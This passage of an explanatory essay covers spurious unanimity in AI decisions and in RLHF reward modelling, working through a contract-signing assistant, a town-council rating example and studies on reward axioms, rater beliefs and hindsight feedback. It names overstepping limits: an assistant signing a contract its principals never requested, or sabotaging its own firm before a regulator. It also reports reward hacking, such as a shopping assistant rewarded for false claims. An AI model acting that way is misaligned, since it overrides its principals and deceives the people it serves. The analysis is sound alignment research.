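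The assistant needs much more justification to sign a different contract that it expects to produce a higher total. Ana and Ben can turn down a contract that it only proposes, but signing one commits them to a result that neither requested. The assistant then has to show that this result is better than both the original contract and the status quo. The critics of spurious unanimity offer no support for this, because their argument that Ana and Ben's agreement is no reason to sign the original contract doesn't provide a reason to sign a different one.

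The danger grows if the assistant can influence the events it predicts. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz, who says the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Once the owners have signed the 16-point contract, their total is 16 if the regulator rejects the product and 10 if it approves it. An assistant that tried to maximize the total by any available means would have a reason to send the regulator evidence against its own firm's product, even though Ana signed because she expected approval.

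## Unanimous ratings in the training of AI systems

Developers can run into conflicting forecasts while training an AI system. Many train their systems on people's ratings, and raters who agree that one answer is better than another may expect it to have opposite effects. Ana and Ben's assistant can ask them about the ruling, but a reward model receives only the raters' choices.

### How choices become rewards

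In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the reward model to give each answer a score, r, that makes the raters' choices between pairs of answers as probable as possible. Halpern and colleagues describe the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses answer A depends only on the gap between A's score and the other answer's. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, and the reward model can score these two answers freely, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If 99 choose A, it is about 4.6. If all 100 choose A, there is no best-fitting gap, because a wider gap always makes their choices more probable. In practice,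 the other comparisons in the data and limits on training keep the gap finite.

The developer next trains the AI system to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If A and B were equally likely before and β is 1, a score gap of 0.85 makes A 2.3 times as likely as B, and a gap of 4.6 makes it 99 times as likely. Agreement among raters therefore has a large effect on what the finished system writes.

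Halpern and colleagues call unanimity the "strongest possible consensus signal", though they don't expect perfect unanimity to be common. A majority can also be spurious. If 70 out of 100 people choose A, 35 of them might want one result and the other 35 the opposite. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent developers record only the majority's choice, so a 70–30 split can enter the training data simply as a preference for A.

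### Two raters and a town council

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to charge drivers to enter the centre, and asks an AI system about the idea. Answer A argues forcefully for the charge, and answer B is a neutral summary. One rater supports the charge and thinks A will persuade the council. The other opposes it and thinks A is so preachy that it will put the council off.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
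|---|---|---|
| Utility if the council adopts the charge | +1 | −1 |
| Utility if it doesn't | −1 | +1 |
| Chance of adoption after reading B | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of adoption after reading A | 70% | 30% |
| Expected utility of B | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

Both raters choose A because each expects to gain 0.4. But if A actually raises the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points, the supporter gains 0.4 and the opponent loses 0.4. If A lowers the chance by 20 points, the gains and losses are reversed. Any change in the chance of adoption helps one rater as much as it hurts the other, so their agreement fails the common-forecast test.

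Signing the contract left Ana and Ben with a lower total than not signing. Here the raters' total is zero whichever answer the council reads, so if the raters' units count equally, neither answer is better for them as a group. The reward model will still learn to score A well above B.

Ana and Ben's agreement covers one contract, but a reward model can spread the mistake to answers that nobody has rated, because it scores them by the features they share with rated ones. It may learn from the two raters that forceful advocacy is good. Suppose it then scores a third, even more forceful answer, which both raters would expect to raise the chance of adoption to 90%. The opponent would expect 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from this answer and reject it, but the reward model might score it highest of all.

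### Requiring reward models to respect unanimity

Researchers who apply social choice theory to RLHF have mostly worried about the opposite failure, in which a reward model overrides a unanimous choice. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) adapted the Pareto principle to reward learning, requiring the reward model to rank A above B whenever every rater does. They proved that a broad family of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can violate this requirement when the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features.

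The violation is surprising because Bradley–Terry satisfies unanimity when every answer can have its own independent score. It occurs because all the answers share one set of weights. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens with a single rater and a model whose weights have a fixed overall size.

To put numbers on their example, suppose the rater gives a weight of 0.1 to the first feature and 1 to the second. Answer X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.01, 0.01). The rater scores them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and so prefers Z to Y. But Y and Z are almost identical, so the model fits the rater's choices best by putting nearly all its weight on the first feature, where X differs greatly from the other two. This gives Z a score of about −0.01, which places it below Y. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement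 among several raters can limit the weights in a similar way without any explicit cap.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail even with more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of a certain type. They show that it holds for weighted sums in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the paired answers are equally far apart. Ge and colleagues instead designed a rule that ranks answers from the top down, favouring those that win the most majority contests but never placing an answer above one that everybody prefers to it.

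Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allowed a small correction to each answer's score and measured how much correction was needed to satisfy unanimity and majority rule. The corrections can't help with answers the model has never seen, so the researchers also looked for weights that needed the least correction. On a dataset of real preferences, these weights produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority choices than those from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Nasipuri and colleagues treat it as obvious that a ranking built from human feedback should agree with any preference all the raters share.

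This isn't obvious for the council's question. These models represent each rater only as a ranking of answers. The theory contains no events or probabilities, so a rater's forecast and values are already merged when the analysis starts. The supporter and the opponent could have identical weights, and any reward model that met the unanimity requirement would rank A above B.

The violations that Ge and colleagues found are still unwelcome, because they depend on how the answers' features are arranged, not on why the raters agree, and so can overturn a sound agreement as easily as an unsound one. If every rater prefers a correct proof to an incorrect one, a reward model that ranks them the other way is faulty. The requirement works well when raters judge something in the answer itself, but it becomes doubtful when they judge what the answer will cause.

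Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are many people, who will seldom all agree. Whoever applies the principles relies on forecasts, which may differ from one principle to the next. For example, a judge might rate risky diet advice as more helpful by assuming the reader will follow it, and as more harmless by assuming the reader won't. This is easier to avoid when a single judge applies all the principles and has to use the same forecast throughout.

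### Evidence that ratings contain beliefs

None of the main studies of raters' beliefs tests whether people choose the same answer because they forecast opposite effects. Several show that a rating depends on what the rater believes, which is one of the conditions for this kind of agreement.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines people's beliefs about the ability of the system being trained. Someone might want a self-driving car to take a short road along a cliff if she thinks it will drive perfectly, and a longer inland road if she doesn't. The researchers showed one group a simulated car driving well and another group a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster option and a more cautious one.

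The study recruited 259 people, 146 of whom passed the quality checks. The final analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

Dandekar and colleagues also used artificial ratings to train simulated agents to cross a grid with dangerous cliff squares. When an agent made no random moves, ratings from raters who knew this led to an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when raters wrongly assumed that it would act randomly half the time. These experiments measure the damage done by wrong beliefs about the agent, but they don't examine raters whose conflicting beliefs lead to the same choice.

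*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) sets out a theory that fits the supporter and the opponent more naturally. Lang and Forré start from an earlier experiment in which an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball, when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened, so that the system learns to grasp the ball rather than hover near it.

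In their model, a rating is the sum of the features the evaluator believes are present, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could infer the values from the ratings. This gives a unique answer if the evaluator's beliefs across the examples cover enough different combinations of features. Otherwise, several sets of values fit the same ratings.

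The same calculation distinguishes the two raters of the council's answers. Each rates A above B by 0.4. The supporter believes that A changes the chance of adoption by +0.2, so she must value adoption over rejection at 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The opponent believes the change is −0.2, so he must value adoption over rejection at 0.4 / −0.2 = −2. A developer who knows their forecasts can therefore infer opposite values from identical ratings. However, Lang and Forré's work is theoretical and concerns one evaluator, whose beliefs are about what the system has done, not about how other people will react.

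Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether ratings express preferences at all. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

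These inconsistencies don't average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13.19 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

Filtering out unstable opinions wouldn't prevent spurious unanimity, which is a different fault. The supporter and the opponent know what they want and would give the same answers next month, so they would pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues come closer to the problem when they discuss the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. They present this as a source of disagreement that consistency checks miss. It could also produce agreement if an answer were better in both senses, but that agreement would be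 harmless because both raters would get what they wanted.

In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. If asked when Malaysia became independent, for instance, people might accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A reward model trained only on the most popular answer would lose the raters' agreement that other answers were also acceptable. The danger in the council's case is nearly the opposite, that the developer keeps an agreement and gives it too much weight.

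### How often people agree for different reasons

The closest evidence about agreement itself comes from a simpler task, natural language inference, in which people read a passage and decide whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations people gave for their decisions into eight kinds of reasoning and compared four people's explanations in each of two datasets.

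When all four people chose the same label, the average agreement between their kinds of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other, where 1 would mean full agreement. When they used three different labels, the averages were 0.50 and 0.54. People who agreed on the label were somewhat more likely to reason alike, but often didn't. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), an earlier analysis of one of these datasets, found that annotators chose the same labels for very different reasons in about 13% of items.

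One person's reasons can also change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares how annotators judged the same statement when the evidence was a text and when it was an image. It examines 850 pairs of explanations, all from items where the pattern of disagreement changed between text and image. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the label but gave a different rationale.

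These studies concern agreement on different grounds, but the grounds need not conflict. One person may point to a word in the passage and another to general knowledge, and both may be right. The annotators also had no stake in the passage. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how common spurious unanimity is in preference ratings, where people may care about the result and disagree about how to bring it about.

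*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that unanimous ratings also hide differences. It found that users requested truthfulness more than any other value, but that they differed in important ways over what they meant by it and sometimes picked the answer with more errors. A record of which answer they picked would not show any of this.

### Collecting the reasons with the ratings

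A developer could ask raters to explain each choice. Participants in Chua and colleagues' study wrote a short justification for each of 963 ratings. Sorting such explanations can be fairly reliable. When a second person classified 100 explanations from each of Hong and colleagues' datasets, agreement between the two classifications was 0.83 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

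Hong and colleagues' scheme, however, would put both raters of the council's answers in the same category. It separates explanations that rely on the text from those that rely on knowledge of the world, and both raters would be drawing on their knowledge of how councils behave. To tell them apart, the developer would need to record which effect each rater expects and whether the rater wants it.

After finding the conflict, the developer shouldn't reverse the label and teach the model that B is better, because the raters' reasons don't support B any more than they support A. Leaving the comparison out, or giving it less weight, is easier to defend. Doing this for one pair of answers would have little effect, but on a subject where most choices depend on disputed predictions, the developer might have few ratings left.

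### Rating outcomes apart from predictions

The developer could instead split the question in two. Raters would judge how good or bad it would be for the council to adopt the charge, and they or somebody else would predict how each answer would affect the council's decision. The reward model would then combine these judgments and predictions.

The calculated gain depends on whether values and forecasts are averaged before or after they are multiplied. Adoption is worth 2 units more than rejection to the supporter and 2 units less to the opponent. The supporter expects A to change the probability of adoption by +0.2, and the opponent expects a change of −0.2. Multiplying each person's value by that person's forecast gives 0.4 in both cases, so the average is 0.4. But the average value and the average forecast are both 0, so multiplying the averages gives 0. The difference is the covariance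 between values and forecasts, which measures how far raters who want adoption more also expect A to promote it more. In this example, the covariance accounts for all of the apparent gain.

Suppose there are three supporters for every opponent, all with the same forecasts as before. The average value of adoption is now (3 × 2 − 2) / 4 = 1, and the average forecast is (3 × 0.2 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.1. Answer A therefore has an expected value of 0.1, a quarter of what the raters themselves expect. The developer still has a reason to favour A, but a much weaker one, and can now see that the opponents want the opposite result.

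Separating the questions exposes a conflict of values that the developer must settle. If a reliable forecast shows that A promotes adoption, the supporters will want A and the opponents B. Comparisons alone don't show how strongly anyone feels. However, Halpern and colleagues report that getting two comparisons from each rater, rather than one, reveals how different types of preference are distributed under certain conditions. For the council's question, a useful second comparison would be between a town with the charge and a town without it, because neither rater needs a forecast to answer.

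This method is much less practical when an answer could have many effects. A rater who prefers a clearer explanation of photosynthesis shouldn't have to assign a value to every possible future in which a student remembers it. The developer could ask the extra questions only about advice, persuasion and decisions, where raters are more likely to choose an answer for its consequences.

### Showing raters what happened

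In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters the consequences before asking for a rating, which removes much of the need to predict them. They worried that a system trained on immediate ratings learns to make people optimistic. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks, because the customer gives the rating before taking the television home.

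In their method, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A separate AI model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs, and an evaluator rates the assistant based on that outcome. The evaluators in training were also AI models. The researchers then compared two assistants in a test with 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios. One assistant was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight.

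| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the participant bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and higher for a suitable product at a good price. The two assistants seemed almost equally good until participants learned what they had bought. The experiment is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward false optimism. It doesn't test conflicting forecasts, because each participant shopped alone and had a clear requirement.

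Hindsight would, however, end the raters' agreement about the council. Suppose A really gives a 70% chance of adoption and B gives 50%, and the developer simulates one decision after each answer. The council adopts the charge only after reading A in 35% of cases and only after reading B in 15%. In the other 50%, the result is the same after both answers. Whenever the results differ, the supporter and the opponent choose different answers. If they choose at random when the results match, their choices will split evenly in the long run, and the reward model will learn to score A and B equally.

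With one supporter and one opponent, this happens even if the simulation is wrong about whether A persuades the council. With three supporters for every opponent, the choices depend on the simulation. When the results differ, 60% of choices will favour A if A raises the simulated chance of adoption to 70%, but only 40% will if A lowers it to 30%. The developer has replaced the raters' many forecasts with one, so a mistake in it affects every rating.

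Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't influence mistakes in the simulation, which makes them less dangerous than mistakes by raters. The product's quality can be simulated without using what the assistant said about it. This safeguard is harder to apply to the council, because the outcome is the council's reaction to the answer. The simulator needs the answer as input to predict that reaction, so training might reward answers that lead to wrong predictions. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages, as they would with a traffic policy.

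### Raters have given no instruction

All these remedies have to come before or during training. A finished system has no list of raters to contact, and many choices combine to shape its behaviour, so their effect can't easily be traced to two people's views about traffic. The developer may be unable to ask the raters either. One dataset that Hong and colleagues discuss doesn't identify which annotator supplied each label, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets seldom include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person.

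The system can still question the person it is serving. If a council officer asks about the charge, it can ask whether she wants a neutral summary or a speech in favour. It can learn from her reply what to write, but not why the two raters preferred the forceful version during training.

The raters' agreement is also easier to set aside than Ana and Ben's, because the raters were not asking an AI system to do something for them. Chua and colleagues asked people whether an answer was acceptable to them, and Dandekar and colleagues told people that their choices would help to improve a self-driving car. A rating is evidence about which answer is better, so a developer who gives the two raters' choice less weight is not refusing a request. Mongin's argument against relying on spurious unanimity therefore applies to ratings, and it is not open to the objection that the assistant should respect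 its principals' decision.

The raters also don't usually bear the consequences. The people in the town will pay the charge or breathe the traffic fumes. The raters are therefore more like Nehring's trustees, who were managing somebody else's money, than his investors.

This could give developers too much power, since they could call an agreement spurious whenever they disliked its effect on the system, and few outsiders see the ratings or the reasons behind them. Developers could reduce this risk by setting the rule before they collect any ratings and applying it to every subject, whichever side the discounted choices favour. They could also keep the original ratings so that others could check the effect of leaving some out.

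Raters and principals can be the same people. If Ana and Ben rate their own assistant's drafts, they will live with the behaviour they reward, and the developer can ask them what they expect. They may also have the authority to decide how the assistant writes for them. But if both give a high rating to a draft that recommends the contract, they have judged only the draft, and the assistant should not treat their ratings as an instruction to sign.
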